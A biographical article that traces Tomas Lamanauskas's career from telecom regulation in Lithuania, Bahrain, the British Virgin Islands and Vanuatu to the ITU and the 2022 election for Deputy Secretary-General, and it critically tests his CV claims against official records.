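# Tomas Lamanauskas: a career from Lithuanian telecom regulation to Deputy Secretary-General of the ITU

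## Education and regulatory work in Lithuania, Bahrain, the British Virgin Islands and Vanuatu, 1999 to 2013

Tomas Lamanauskas is a Lithuanian lawyer and telecommunications regulator who has been Deputy Secretary-General of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, since 1 January 2023. His four-year term runs until the end of 2026. He began as a company lawyer in Vilnius in 1999, and by 2013 he had worked on telecommunications rules for the authorities of Lithuania, Bahrain, the British Virgin Islands and Vanuatu.

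European governments founded the ITU in 1865 so that telegrams could cross their borders. It now has 194 Member States, each with one vote, and some 900 companies, universities and other organisations as non-voting members. Three technical offices, the Bureaux, each with its own director, do most of the specialised work. The Radiocommunication Bureau manages the sharing of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. The Standardization Bureau supports the experts who write common technical standards, and the Development Bureau helps poorer countries build networks. The directors rank below the Secretary-General, at present Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States, and the Deputy Secretary-General. The Member States elect all five officials at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest governing body, which meets every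 four years. As a candidate, Lamanauskas told ITU News Magazine (2022) that the deputy has "probably the least-defined role on the team", though most people take it to mean a chief operating officer.

National regulatory authorities, not the ITU, license telephone companies and set tariffs, and Lamanauskas spent most of his early career in them. The *Annual Report 2011* of Vanuatu's Telecommunications and Radiocommunications Regulator (TRR) describes the job. The regulator issues licences to companies that sell telecom services and to users of radio spectrum, then checks that licence holders keep to their terms on such things as billing, advertising, complaints and quality of service. It also advises the minister on policy, but it must decide individual cases independently. TRR listed the separation of policy, regulation and operation among the conditions for lasting competition. Under this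 arrangement, a minister sets the goals, a regulator applies the rules and companies run the networks. The separation guards against conflicts of interest, because a government that owns part of the old monopoly, or a minister who favours one operator, has a motive to bend the rules.

Nearly all the detail about these years comes from *Tomas' Priorities for ITU*, a brochure with a long CV that the Government of the Republic of Lithuania issued to win votes for his 2022 candidacy. The job titles and dates are probably accurate, since any former employer could contradict them. The results deserve more caution, because the CV often lists a prize or a market statistic beside a post without explaining how they are connected.

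According to his CV, he holds four master's degrees and started three of them after he had begun working. He studied law at Vilnius University from 1997 to 2002, working as a lawyer for the last three of those years. From 2004 to 2007, he held a senior post in Vilnius while taking a master's in telecommunications regulation and policy from the University of the West Indies in Trinidad and Tobago. He took a master's in public administration at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2011 and 2012, between two jobs on small islands, and the Sloan Master in leadership and strategy at London Business School in 2019.

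### Lithuania, 1999 to 2007

His first legal job, from November 1999 to October 2001, was as legal adviser at Lietuvos telekomo verslo sprendimai, a subsidiary of the incumbent telephone company, a former monopoly. The subsidiary served about 600 of the incumbent's largest business customers. He then moved to the new Communications Regulatory Authority (RRT in Lithuanian), where he set up the first legal department and led it until October 2004.

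The timing made this a bigger job. The incumbent's exclusive right to fixed telephony ran out at the end of 2002, and Lithuania joined the European Union in May 2004. Ending a legal monopoly changes little by itself, because a new company's customers can call only one another until the incumbent connects the two networks, and the incumbent has an incentive to delay or overcharge. The regulator therefore needs the legal power to order interconnection and settle disputes over its price, and its lawyers have to write orders that survive an appeal by a company with a larger legal team. Under the rules that the EU adopted in 2002, a regulator must also define each market, examine whether any operator has significant power in it, and impose on that operator only the obligations that the finding justifies, and each of these decisions can be challenged in court.

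Preparing to join the EU added to the regulator's work. A candidate country must accept EU law as it stands and can negotiate only for extra time to apply it. In the telecommunications chapter, Lithuania had to show that its laws matched the directives and that an independent body existed to enforce them. Governments conduct these talks, and a regulator's lawyers help prepare drafts, comparisons of national and EU law, and answers to the European Commission's questions. The Lithuanian parliament passed a new electronic communications law in April 2004, weeks before accession.

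The CV lists the successful opening of the market, the successful end of the accession talks and a working legal department as achievements of this post. The first two happened, but they were the work of a parliament, a government and a whole authority, and the CV does not attribute any specific law, order or negotiating position to him. The legal department was his direct responsibility as head of legal. RRT also gave him an award for "laying foundations for legal regulation of electronic communications", which is the closest thing to an assessment of his own work, though it came from his employer.

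In October 2004 he became RRT's deputy general director, in charge of strategy, legal affairs and European and international cooperation, and in November 2005 he joined its board. RRT's *Congratulations to Tomas Lamanauskas on winning the election for ITU Deputy Secretary-General* (2022) confirms that he held the post from 2004 to 2007. It is good evidence of his employment but not of how well he did the job, because RRT's experts had worked on his campaign for almost two years.

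The results claimed for this period are three rankings from 2005. The research firm Informa ranked Lithuania's mobile penetration the highest in the world, the European Commission ranked its mobile tariffs among the lowest in Europe, and a Finnish ministry ranked its broadband tariffs the lowest in Europe. These rankings come from outsiders, but penetration counts subscriptions per head, so a person with two SIM cards counts twice, and a price war between operators can push it above 100% without connecting anyone new. Lamanauskas had been deputy director for a few months when 2005 began, and prices that year resulted mostly from competition that had been building for some time. He told ITU News Magazine, more modestly, that he had "contributed" to opening the market.

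He also taught at Vilnius University from September 2002 to January 2007, rising from teaching assistant to assistant professor. His courses covered EU competition law, information technology law, electronic commerce and international law. According to his CV, he was one of a small group of lecturers who brought information technology law into the university's curricula and founded its Informatics Law Centre. His first contact with the ITU came in the same years, when he took part in its Plenipotentiary Conference and its development conference of 2006.

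### Bahrain and the British Virgin Islands, 2007 to 2011

In February 2007 Lamanauskas moved to Bahrain as deputy general director of the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority, the second-ranking post there. He was responsible for the authority's strategy and main strategic programmes, and had a say in overall policy for the sector. Bahrain had passed its telecommunications law in 2002 and had already ended the monopoly of its incumbent, Batelco. The authority still had the slower task of making competition work against a company that owned most of the network.

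It is hard to establish what he did about it. For this post, his CV lists no measures, only two prizes that the authority won for 2009: "Most Progressive Regulator of the Year" from the SAMENA Telecommunications Council, a trade association for the Middle East, South Asia and North Africa, and Regulator of the Year from the trade magazine CommsMEA. He left in June 2009, so he was there for only half of that year. Customers might also disagree with an industry body about which regulators are progressive. In the interview, he said he helped to develop the regulatory regime and establish the authority, but the second claim is generous, since the authority was more than four years old when he arrived. One piece of work credited to him personally is coordinating a working group of Arab regulators on mobile roaming charges, presumably while he was in Bahrain.

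Lamanauskas first ran a regulatory authority in the British Virgin Islands, where he was chief executive and a board member of the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission from June 2009 to June 2011. The territory had about 28,000 people at the time and had set up the commission under a 2006 act. Much of the work he lists prepared the young commission to regulate operators. It included a new internal structure, new hires and better equipment for monitoring the radio spectrum.

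The commission also reviewed the state of competition, which a regulator must do before it can put special obligations on a dominant company. It wrote frameworks for consumer protection and for how operators should prepare for and respond to disasters. When residents worried about radiation from mobile masts, it worked with a regional university and an international standards body to measure the levels across the whole territory. The islands also gained a data centre led by private companies and an Internet exchange point, where local networks hand traffic to each other directly instead of sending it abroad and back.

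Lamanauskas can be tied more closely to the measures here than in Vilnius or Manama, because a chief executive answers for what the office does. The list is good evidence of what the commission worked on, but it does little to show what effect the work had. The Government of the Republic of Lithuania says that the review strengthened competition and the survey calmed the public, but it offers no prices, market shares or outside assessments to support either claim.

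### Vanuatu, 2012 to 2013

The boldest claims concern Lamanauskas's post in Vanuatu, which is also the one post where they can be checked against a regulator's own papers and official orders. The country has 63 inhabited islands in the South Pacific and had 235,000 people at its 2009 census. In 1992 its government gave Telecom Vanuatu Limited (TVL) a twenty-year monopoly. In 2007, according to the regulator, TRR, the government gave up its one-third share in the company in exchange for an early end to the exclusive rights. A rival, Digicel, launched mobile service in 2008. The Republic of Vanuatu's *Telecommunications And Radiocommunications Regulation Act* (2009) then gave the regulator a statutory basis, with sections on licences, a universal access fund and, importantly for later events, the suspension of the regulator.

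Lamanauskas says the government brought him in after "a destructive showdown" between the regulator and the minister for the sector. Official records support his account of a quarrel and show that it ended before he arrived. In November 2011 the Council of Ministers created an Office of the Government Chief Information Officer under the Prime Minister, who was to take over telecommunications. A notice issued on 10 February 2012 suspended the regulator, Alan Horne. An order of 6 March in the Republic of Vanuatu's *Official Gazette* (2012) transferred telecommunications from the Ministry of Infrastructure and Public Utilities to the Prime Minister's Office, with effect from 23 November 2011. Because the order was backdated, the infrastructure ministry had, on paper, already lost the portfolio when the suspension was issued. Six days after the transfer order, the Republic of Vanuatu's *Official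 Gazette* (2012) carried another order in which the Prime Minister, Meltek Sato Kilman Livtuvanu, revoked the suspension. The regulatory body, now called TRBR, attributed the transfer partly to the suspension notice in *The transfer of the telecommunications portfolio from the Ministry of Public Utilities*.

Lamanauskas joined the new office as policy adviser in July 2012, four months after the revocation. His task was to write a policy for the sector, design the institutions around it and train senior officials. Horne, the regulator, had asked in April to go home to Wales, and TRR's *New Telecommunications & Radiocommunications Regulator announced* names Ronald Box as his successor from 1 December.

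Moving the portfolio changed which politician oversaw the regulator, but it left the regulator exposed to political pressure. A court judgment published by PacLII, the Pacific Islands' online legal library, records that a later Prime Minister suspended a later regulator in October 2017. The regulator alleged that the respondents in the case had demanded particular regulatory decisions from her and threatened her with dismissal. An adviser on a contract of less than a year probably could not have protected the regulator from political pressure.

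The first product was a National ICT Policy, a general plan for information and communications technology. The CV cites praise for it from May 2013. Dan McGarry of the Pacific Institute of Public Policy, a think tank, called it "a genuinely historic achievement", Box found it excellent, and the Pacific chapter of the Internet Society commended the government's open consultation. Box was well informed, since his office would have to carry out the policy, but he was also speaking about his own government's work. All three were judging the text and the process behind it before there were any results. The regulator's programme for the following year, TRR's *2014 and onwards work plan* (2014), is better evidence that the policy mattered, because it takes its tasks from the 2013 ICT policy and a universal access policy of the same year.

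Universal access policy is the set of rules and funds meant to bring service to people the market would leave out, which in Vanuatu means most of the smaller islands. The 2009 act already provided for such a policy, and by 2011 TRR had run a pilot that connected a school, a health centre and the surrounding community at Rensarie on the island of Malekula, so "redeveloped", the word Lamanauskas used in the interview, is more accurate than the CV's "developed". Under the 2013 version, operators are either "players", who build in places without adequate service, or "payers", who contribute money. The goal, according to ITU's *Country Profile Vanuatu*, was to reach 98% of the population with at least 2 megabits per second by January 2018.

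Construction followed, and in January 2015 TRBR's *Latest news* reported on a new TVL site at Loh, in the remote Torres islands, chosen under the policy. Programmes presented in Vanuatu Government's *Theme 2014* (2014) were to bring 15 computer labs and 1,000 tablets to schools and communities, and to help up to ten rural Internet cafes. According to the CV, the policy also cut the public cost of setting up each Internet access point to less than a tenth of what it had been, but the CV gives neither figure.

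Lamanauskas told ITU News Magazine that the policy is "credited with" mobile coverage of 98.8% of the population and broadband coverage of 86.2%. Coverage means that a signal reaches where people live, whether or not they can afford to use it. Mobile networks had been spreading since 2008, so a large part of the 98.8% was there before the policy. The broadband figure is a better measure of the policy because the target was for broadband, and 86.2% is well below the target of 98%. It is still a respectable result for such a scattered country. The policy he worked on helped bring it about, but the operators built the sites and the regulator spent years supervising them, nearly all of it after he had left.

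Until 2014 Vanuatu reached the rest of the world by satellite, which kept Internet access slow and expensive. Several groups had proposed a submarine cable, but TRR noted that at the end of 2011 private investors still had not raised the money. Lamanauskas was then on the government team that negotiated with a private company for the country's first cable, a link to Fiji that the firm Interchange owns.

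He has given differing accounts of how quickly the cable lowered prices. According to his CV, it "became operational in January 2014" and the regulator reported a 70% fall in Internet prices that November, which allows up to ten months for the fall. In the 2022 interview, he described the cable as "immediately cutting broadband prices by 70 per cent and nearly doubling subscriptions".

The regulator's notices from the time are hard to reconcile with the second. The cable came ashore in late November 2013, and TRR reported in its *Official response to Facebook/vignet debate* that commercial negotiations over connection were continuing after the tests. They were still unfinished on 4 February 2014, when TRR acknowledged in its *Official response to queries/debate raised in Facebook-YTS* (2014) that they had lasted "a considerable time". Operators cannot pass on savings from a cable before they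 have bought capacity on it. An ITU overview (2015) puts the start of operation in March or April 2014, with a threefold rise in bandwidth. The cable was probably ready in January and began carrying the operators' traffic in spring. Prices may well have dropped steeply during 2014, but not immediately.

The size of the fall is less certain than its timing. The interview cites the regulator's annual report for 2014 as the source of the 70% figure. TRBR's *2014 Statistics*, the regulator's market review of that year, reports lower prices and attributes better speed and capacity to the cable, but gives no percentage for the change, so for now the figure rests on Lamanauskas's account of what the regulator found. The CV and the interview also differ on what became cheaper. One has "Internet prices" and the other "broadband prices", and neither specifies whether that means a monthly subscription,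 a megabyte of data or the wholesale capacity that operators buy. The price per megabyte could fall by 70% while household bills hardly changed, if people bought larger packages.

TRBR attributed the near-doubling of subscriptions partly to a change in how it counted them. In 2014 it began to include people whose handsets could use mobile data, such as owners of 3G phones who may seldom have gone online. The total does not show how much of the growth was real, but TRBR said some of it was, and named the cable, promotions and the popularity of Facebook and YouTube among the causes.

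The cable was still important. International bandwidth grew by more than 650% in the years after January 2014 (TRR, 2017), and TRBR's *2015 Statistics* attributed the growth of industry revenue in 2014 and 2015 particularly to the cable. Lamanauskas's role was as a member of the negotiating team. Interchange owned the cable, while the operators bought the capacity and set retail prices, which they had a reason to lower because they had been competing since 2008. Lamanauskas left Port Vila in May 2013, half a year before the cable landed, for a corporate strategy job at the ITU.

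## ITU corporate strategy, VEON and the pandemic response, 2013 to 2022

Lamanauskas headed the ITU's Corporate Strategy Division in Geneva from June 2013 to December 2015. Unlike the regulators he had worked for, which could give orders to companies, the ITU cannot give orders to its Member States. They adopt its plans and resolutions themselves, usually by consensus, but consensus had broken down badly six months before he arrived.

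According to his CV, which the ITU published with a vision statement in *Candidacy for the post of Deputy Secretary-General* (2021), his division prepared the organisation's strategy and plans, sought agreement on them among the ITU's offices and members, and reported on the results. It also handled Internet policy and cybersecurity, the subjects on which the members disagreed most.

### The split at WCIT-12

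The failure came at the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12) in Dubai in December 2012, where 151 Member States met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty from 1988, when state monopolies still carried most international calls. Under the treaty's payment system, the country where a call began paid the country where it ended, often at a rate far above cost. Rich countries made more of the calls, so the payments in effect subsidized poorer ones. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, explain in their account of the conference that competition and Internet telephony had since reduced that income.

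The hardest question was whether the ITU should have a role in governing the Internet. Non-governmental organizations run the Internet's naming and addressing system. ICANN, a non-profit based in the United States, oversees domain names, and regional registries hand out numerical addresses. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and several others backed texts that would give states the right to manage these resources. The United States, the United Kingdom and their allies wanted to keep the Internet out of the treaty. Much of the dispute was about who gets to vote, since only governments can vote at the ITU.

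Spam divided the delegates in a similar way. Some African countries insisted on a clause against it because spam used up a large share of their international bandwidth. Opponents replied that such a clause could give governments an excuse to filter content.

The treaty did not mention the Internet, and Russia's language went into a non-binding resolution. Countries split over a sentence on human rights. On the second-to-last night, a group of them asked to add a right for states to use international telecommunication services. Sudan and Cuba, both under sanctions at the time, had come up with the idea. Iran called for a vote, the only official one of the conference, and the addition passed. The chairman declared the treaty approved, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and others announced that they would not sign. Of the countries present, 89 signed and 55 did not.

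Pepper and Sharp blame this late addition more than any other point of disagreement. Cisco had a commercial interest in keeping regulators away from the Internet, but the ITU's own account, *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated International* (2012), confirms that delegates decided the clause by a vote.

### How PP-14 reached consensus

The next Plenipotentiary Conference, PP-14, met in Busan, South Korea, from 20 October to 7 November 2014. It could easily have gone the same way, because Edward Snowden had since revealed the extent of American surveillance. *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference* (Ermert, 2014) described the proposals that followed. India wanted studies of an addressing system that would show which country an address belongs to, and of ways to keep domestic traffic within the country. The Arab group asked the ITU to start discussing a legal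 instrument against mass surveillance. Russia revived the idea of making the ITU a registry for Internet addresses. New Zealand objected that India's plan would mean redesigning existing networks, and the American ambassador, Daniel Sepulveda, argued that privacy was outside the ITU's remit.

None of these proposals was adopted, but the governments behind them won some smaller concessions. The revised texts acknowledge that governments are stakeholders in the Internet, and that each country has a legitimate interest in decisions about its own country-code domain, such as .in for India. Latin American countries dropped their proposal for a separate resolution on Internet exchange points once the existing resolutions covered the subject. European countries secured open consultations, online and in person, for the ITU Council's working group on Internet policy, though some had wanted to open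 the group completely. Delegates then approved four revised Internet resolutions by consensus, according to the conference bulletin (ITU, 2014). An Internet Society report, *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference* (Wentworth, 2014), also recorded that there was no voting.

Lamanauskas's CV says he "secured full Member States' consensus" on the ITU's role in Internet matters and cybersecurity, reversing the breakdown of 2012. Member States did reach consensus, but "secured" overstates his role. They negotiated the texts in a group under Fabio Bigi of Italy, which met for more than 50 hours, including two weekends. ITU's *Twelfth Meeting of the Working Group of the Plenary* (2014), a captioned record of the session that approved the texts, shows one delegation after another thanking Bigi. Saudi Arabia and India also thanked an ITU official, Preetam Maloor, by name, but nobody who spoke about the texts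 mentioned Lamanauskas.

That silence is only weak evidence against his having played a part. Delegates tend to thank the official who worked on the drafts with them, and a head of division does much of his work beforehand, in briefing papers and private conversations. Lamanauskas's division handled internet policy, so Maloor probably worked closely with him. Lamanauskas may well have helped the governments to agree, but so did many others, some of whom also claimed credit. The US State Department, in a note that Scoop reprinted as *International Telecommunication Union 2014* (2014), called the American delegation's leadership "instrumental". The Register's *UN takeover of internet postponed indefinitely* (2014) attributed the result largely to concerted pressure from Western governments and their specialist advisers.

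The repair had also begun before he took up his post. A month earlier, in May 2013, the ITU held a policy forum that Ermert describes as an attempt to return to consensus. In March 2014 the US government announced that it would hand over its oversight of the Internet's core naming and numbering functions, which probably eased one of the main grievances. In Busan, Iran's delegate urged other governments to take part in planning the handover.

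Members reached agreement at PP-14 largely by leaving things out, so the conference did not reverse the split. They decided early on not to change the ITU's founding treaty, and according to the Internet Society's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference Is Coming To a Close* (2014), they "agreed not to agree" on a definition of information and communications technology (ICT), the ITU's own field. They also left the ITU's role in cybersecurity unchanged. They sent the disputed Dubai treaty to an expert group and left the 2018 conference to decide whether to attempt another revision. India did not press its proposal because time had run out, and asked for the discussion to continue elsewhere.

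Oxford Analytica's *Global consensus masks splits on internet governance* questioned whether the return to consensus would last. Lamanauskas was more positive in his interview with ITU News Magazine, saying, "When we looked for common ground, we found it." The members did reach agreement, but on a narrower range of issues than they had fought over in Dubai.

### The strategic plan and the Connect 2020 Agenda

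He has a better claim to the ITU's strategic plan for 2016 to 2019, because his division was responsible for preparing it. His CV says that he "spearheaded" its development. That is plausible among ITU staff, though the members also did much of the work. According to a speech that ITU (2014) published before the conference, a Council working group spent more than a year on the draft. A committee led by Caroline Greenway of Australia then reviewed it in Busan.

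The plan followed results-based management, which means planning and budgeting by stated outcomes and indicators rather than by activities. An organisation that holds workshops, for example, must first state what they should change and how it will detect that change. Brazil's delegate explained in Busan that the ITU's plan starts from four strategic goals. Each goal is supported by objectives, some for a single part of the ITU and some shared, and each objective has outcomes, meaning changes in the outside world.

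The ITU links its budget to its objectives through outputs, such as standards, training courses and conferences. It assigns each output to an objective, so the members can see roughly what they are paying for each objective. If an objective's indicators do not move, they can ask whether the outputs are worth the cost. This was useful in 2014, when the members kept the unit in which they pay their contributions at 318,000 Swiss francs and the financial plan relied on efficiency savings, so somebody had to decide what to cut.

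The four goals were growth, inclusiveness, sustainability, and innovation and partnership. Their numerical targets for 2020 included giving 55% of the world's households Internet access, getting 60% of people to use the Internet, and halving the volume of redundant electronic waste. The ITU could not meet such targets by itself because it does not build networks or recycle telephones. Brazil's delegate acknowledged this by defining outcomes as results "not entirely within the control of the ITU".

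This was the reason for the Connect 2020 Agenda, a separate resolution that took the goals and targets out of the ITU's own plan and invited governments, companies and other organisations to work towards them. Ministers from about 50 countries endorsed the idea the day before PP-14 opened. Korea presented the resolution on behalf of 13 sponsors, including Lithuania, and the working group approved it unanimously.

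The CV makes two further claims about Connect 2020, and both are somewhat overstated. It describes the agenda as the first in which governments agreed on "tangible targets" for global ICT development. But the resolution refers to earlier targets that the World Summit on the Information Society had set for 2015, so the claim depends on whether those count as "tangible".

According to the CV, more than 100 countries also set out national commitments in support. In its closing press release, ITU (2014) counted 107 policy statements at the conference, and Houlin Zhao, the incoming Secretary-General, told delegates that a large majority of the countries making them had expressed strong commitment to the agenda. If these are the commitments Lamanauskas counted, nearly every statement would have had to include one, and commitments made in ministers' speeches are not binding.

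His CV quotes praise for the plan from the ITU's Independent Management Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts who advise on audit, risk and internal control. In January 2014 the committee supported the "excellent and innovative approaches adopted", including the use of risk management at the strategic level. A year later it commended "impressive progress made in a short period of time" on the operational side, where his division had updated the performance indicators and introduced a risk management process.

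This is the most independent praise he can cite for any of his posts up to then, although he chose which phrases to quote. It applies to the plan's design, because the plan took effect only in 2016, after he had left. The ITU kept the framework for its 2020 to 2023 plan, which suggests that the members found it usable. But Lamanauskas wrote in 2021 that the organisation still had to complete the move to results-based management.

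The CV lists several smaller results from these years. The ITU rose from below twentieth place into the top five UN agencies for compliance with the recommendations of the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external oversight body, though the CV gives no dates or compliance rates. The ITU also consulted the public on its strategy, which he describes as a first for a UN organisation. He also launched a programme for young policymakers. The press release confirms that it took place in Busan and that the city paid for 35 young delegates from developing countries to attend.

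### VEON, 2016 to 2019

In January 2016 Lamanauskas, a former telecoms regulator, became group director of public policy at VimpelCom, an Amsterdam-based telecoms group later renamed VEON. He stayed until March 2019. Capacity's *Former Veon executive is ITU deputy secretary-general* (2022), a trade press report, confirms the post and the starting date. According to his CV, the group had more than 210 million customers and over $9 billion in turnover. Its 13 markets included Russia, Ukraine, Italy, Algeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Laos.

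In a group operating in 13 countries, each national company is licensed separately, deals with its own regulator and has its own chief regulatory officer, who knows the local law and officials. A group director works out common positions on shared issues, such as data protection, cybersecurity and mobile payments, and helps the national officers argue for them. He also has to keep subsidiaries from contradicting each other in what they tell their governments. Lamanauskas also represented VEON at the ITU, the World Economic Forum and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

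The achievements listed on his CV are much the same as his duties. He coordinated the regulatory officers, built a "virtual" policy team across the group and wrote its digital policy strategy. The CV mentions no law, licence or ruling that turned out differently because of him. This omission is common in his line of work, where success often means a ministry quietly drops a bad idea, but it leaves outsiders little to check.

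Lamanauskas's most specific claim is that he cleared the "regulatory and policy hurdles" to launching the VEON Personal Internet Platform, an app that combined messaging, content, a marketplace and account management. He does not say what the hurdles were, but some are easy to guess. When a licensed operator offers a messaging app, a regulator may apply the operator's licence duties to it, such as helping with lawful interception, while unlicensed foreign apps do not face them. Russia requires companies to store its citizens' personal data on servers inside the country. In Italy, EU rules on equal treatment of traffic limit how far an operator can favour its own app, for instance by not charging for the data it uses.

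Any of these could have delayed a launch, and an app meant for many countries would have faced different ones in each. The claim covers only the launch. The CV includes no user numbers and no information on whether the platform lasted, so it cannot show that clearing the hurdles helped VEON much.

### Envision Associates and the ITU's pandemic work

After VEON, Lamanauskas became managing partner of Envision Associates, a London firm that advises on public affairs, policy, regulation and strategy in telecommunications and digital technology. His CV names only one client, the ITU, which took him on as a special adviser in April 2020, weeks into the pandemic lockdowns. He worked first on crisis strategy and later on partnerships. OpenUK's *Tomas Lamanauskas*, a speaker profile from the time, lists him in the Telecommunication Development Bureau, which Doreen Bogdan-Martin then directed.

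The first project was the Global Network Resiliency Platform, or REG4COVID, a website where governments, regulators and companies could share what they were doing. Lockdowns had moved work, school and much of social life onto home connections within days, and regulators everywhere faced the same questions about how to keep networks running. Lamanauskas wrote in his vision statement that "we" launched the platform in one week. According to his CV, he initiated it and supported its launch. A website like this is cheap and quick to build, and speed mattered a lot at the time. He offers no evidence of how much regulators learned from it.

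Connect2Recover followed. The programme was meant to help less well-connected countries strengthen their digital infrastructure so that people could work, study, shop and see a doctor remotely, during the pandemic and possible later ones. According to his CV, Lamanauskas "initiated and designed" it. The vision statement differs slightly, saying that some Member States came to the ITU to ask what it could do and how they could support the work. The ITU staff biography *Mr. Sameer Sharma* names Sharma as the programme's global lead, so Lamanauskas's part was probably the design and the early fundraising.

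His CV puts the money raised at around $2 million, of which ITU records confirm $562,500. ITU's *Partnerships with and without financial contributions* (2021) lists the Development Bureau's agreements from January 2020 to March 2021. The only one for Connect2Recover is a contribution of that amount from the King Salman Humanitarian Aid and Relief Centre in Saudi Arabia, which took effect on 15 March 2021. The rest may have come between then and October 2021, when Lithuania submitted the CV, or through arrangements that the list does not cover. If most of it came later, he had helped to start the programme but had probably stopped advising the ITU by the time it arrived.

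He also brought together a group that became the Partnership Dialogue for Connectivity. Its members included Facebook, Microsoft, SpaceX, the GSMA, an association of satellite operators and Loon, Alphabet's balloon Internet company, along with UNICEF, the UN Global Compact and the World Economic Forum. Mobile operators, satellite companies and balloon companies compete to connect the same remote places, so it was useful to have them discuss how their technologies might work together. The CV presents the dialogue as the achievement and mentions no network or investment that resulted from it.

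The official candidacy paper and the campaign brochure both date the engagement from April 2020 to March 2020, which is impossible. An undated notice from Lithuania's Ministry of Transport and Communications, *Tomas Lamanauskas nominated as a candidate for a high position*, lists the adviser's post among his current functions. Lithuania's diplomatic note of 7 May 2021, which the ITU reproduced in *Candidature au poste de Vice-Secrétaire général* (2021), refers to the post in the past tense. The engagement had therefore ended by early May 2021, and the intended end date was probably March 2021. The same note nominated him as Lithuania's candidate for Deputy Secretary-General.

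## The 2022 election in Bucharest

The campaign began with Lithuania's diplomatic note and lasted almost seventeen months, until Member States voted at PP-22 in Bucharest on 29 September 2022. Governments nominate the candidates for the ITU's top posts and only governments vote, so a candidate depends heavily on his own country's diplomats.

### How the ITU elects its leaders

Other UN agencies elect only their head, but the ITU's members elect five officials. The ITU's constitution gives every member the right to nominate candidates, and a nomination requires little formality. Samoa's note for Gisa Fuatai Purcell, which the ITU circulated in May 2022, names the candidate, the post and the term, and summarises her career in two paragraphs. Nominations close 28 days before the conference.

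According to the ITU's guide to its elections, a Member State that has fallen behind on its payments to the ITU cannot use its one vote. Each delegation must also bring credentials signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister. A state can give its vote to another delegation, as several small states did in Bucharest. The United States held the Marshall Islands' vote, and Australia held Tuvalu's.

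Delegations vote by secret ballot. To win, a candidate needs more than half of the votes, excluding blank and invalid papers. If no candidate gets a majority, the conference holds a second ballot and, if necessary, a third, each at least six hours after the previous result. If the third ballot produces no majority, the two leading candidates go into a fourth at least twelve hours later.

The long intervals give governments time to bargain and withdraw candidates, but the conference can shorten them, as it did that week in the contest for director of the Development Bureau. According to ITU's *Minutes of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (2022), Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe led the second ballot with 81 of 181 votes, ten short of a majority. Two of his three rivals then withdrew. Nigeria asked for a third ballot the same evening because many delegates would soon be leaving, and after a break of less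 than an hour Zavazava won by 101 votes to 63.

An official may serve at most two four-year terms in the same post but may then run for a different one. Chaesub Lee of South Korea was therefore eligible to run for Deputy Secretary-General after serving two terms as director of the Standardization Bureau.

### Lithuania's campaign

Lithuania's Ministry of Transport and Communications first proposed nominating Lamanauskas. The ITU published his candidacy on 11 October 2021, a month before Lee's and seven months before Purcell's, according to ITU records. RRT counts almost two years of campaigning, which must include preparations before the diplomatic note.

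The campaign lasted more than a year and involved the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications, RRT, the foreign and economy ministries and the country's leaders, according to the transport ministry's statement from the day of the vote, *Unprecedented achievement*. The European Union considered the ITU elections strategically important and backed Lamanauskas unanimously. The transport minister, Marius Skuodis, travelled to Bucharest to present him as the Lithuanian and EU candidate, according to the ministry's *Marius Skuodis is going to the International Telecommunication Union's Conference in Romania*.

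### His three priorities

Lamanauskas ran on partnerships for connectivity, climate and sustainability, and a better-managed organisation. The fullest account of his platform is the vision statement that the ITU published with his candidacy.

The first priority was mainly funding for networks. He wrote that 93% of unconnected people lived in lower- and middle-income countries, and that the private sector would supply an estimated 75% of the investment needed to reach everyone. Telephone companies were no longer the only possible investors. He also had in mind private equity, infrastructure funds, firms that own masts or fibre, and "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres. The ITU would bring them together with governments and help those governments create conditions that would attract investment. He wanted these partnerships to involve all three Bureaux and cover everything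 from small community networks to satellites.

This was a sensible use of an agency that does not build networks itself. But he set no target for how much money to raise or how many people to connect, so members had no figure to judge him by later.

He called net zero emissions by 2050 "an absolute minimum" and wanted more of the industry to promise it by 2030, as some companies already had. He wanted the ITU to help the industry cut its own emissions, help others use technology to cut theirs, and keep working on electronic waste. He told ITU News Magazine that every ITU project and standard "should have a climate lens". He was "especially passionate" about disaster communications, because early warnings and rescuers depend on networks, and a warmer climate brings more frequent disasters. He said he had seen this himself in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

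The third priority, an organisation "fit for the times", was closest to the deputy's job. Lamanauskas wanted results-based management to cover finance and daily operations as well as strategy. He proposed replacing "box-ticking" controls with risk-based checks, and giving staff more responsibility and regional offices more authority. He also wanted to use more experts on loan from national administrations and more young professionals, so that the staff would better reflect the membership.

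A deputy can change a good deal about how the ITU is managed if the Secretary-General agrees, but has much less influence over investment or emissions, which depend on companies and governments. Lamanauskas seems to have known this, since he promised to work with the Secretary-General and the directors and called running the ITU "a team sport".

He also promised to keep the ITU neutral. He said that when members could not agree, they should work on what they could agree on and keep talking about the rest, which was roughly how PP-14 had worked.

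He did not mention artificial intelligence in the vision statement, the interview or the English text of the Lithuanian government's brochure. When the magazine asked him about the role of digital technologies, he talked about the 2.7 billion people still offline and about the climate.

### Chaesub Lee and Gisa Fuatai Purcell

Lee had by far the longest record at the ITU. He told ITU News Magazine (2022) that he had been involved with it for 35 years, 27 of them as a technical expert and eight as director of the Standardization Bureau. Cha reported in *Lee Jaeseop, Director General of ITU Standardization Bureau, Challenges to Become Korea's* that Lee had earlier worked as a network specialist at the Korean telephone company KT and at two research institutes. In his candidacy paper, Lee listed around 300 new or revised technical standards a year as part of his work as director.

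Lamanauskas's rival campaigned on the theme of a "trusted ICT platform". He wanted more resilient networks and services, greater technical competence inside the ITU, and closer cooperation among its offices. He saw the deputy as a "harmonizer" between the Secretary-General and the three directors, and argued that the role required deep knowledge and experience. This was a fair argument from someone who had been one of those directors, and Lamanauskas, who had run a division, could not match it.

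In his campaign, Lee listed AI first among the technologies changing daily life. He claimed credit for launching the UN artificial intelligence platform AI for Good and a related initiative on road safety. He proposed widening AI for Good into "Technology for Good" and "Investment for Good".

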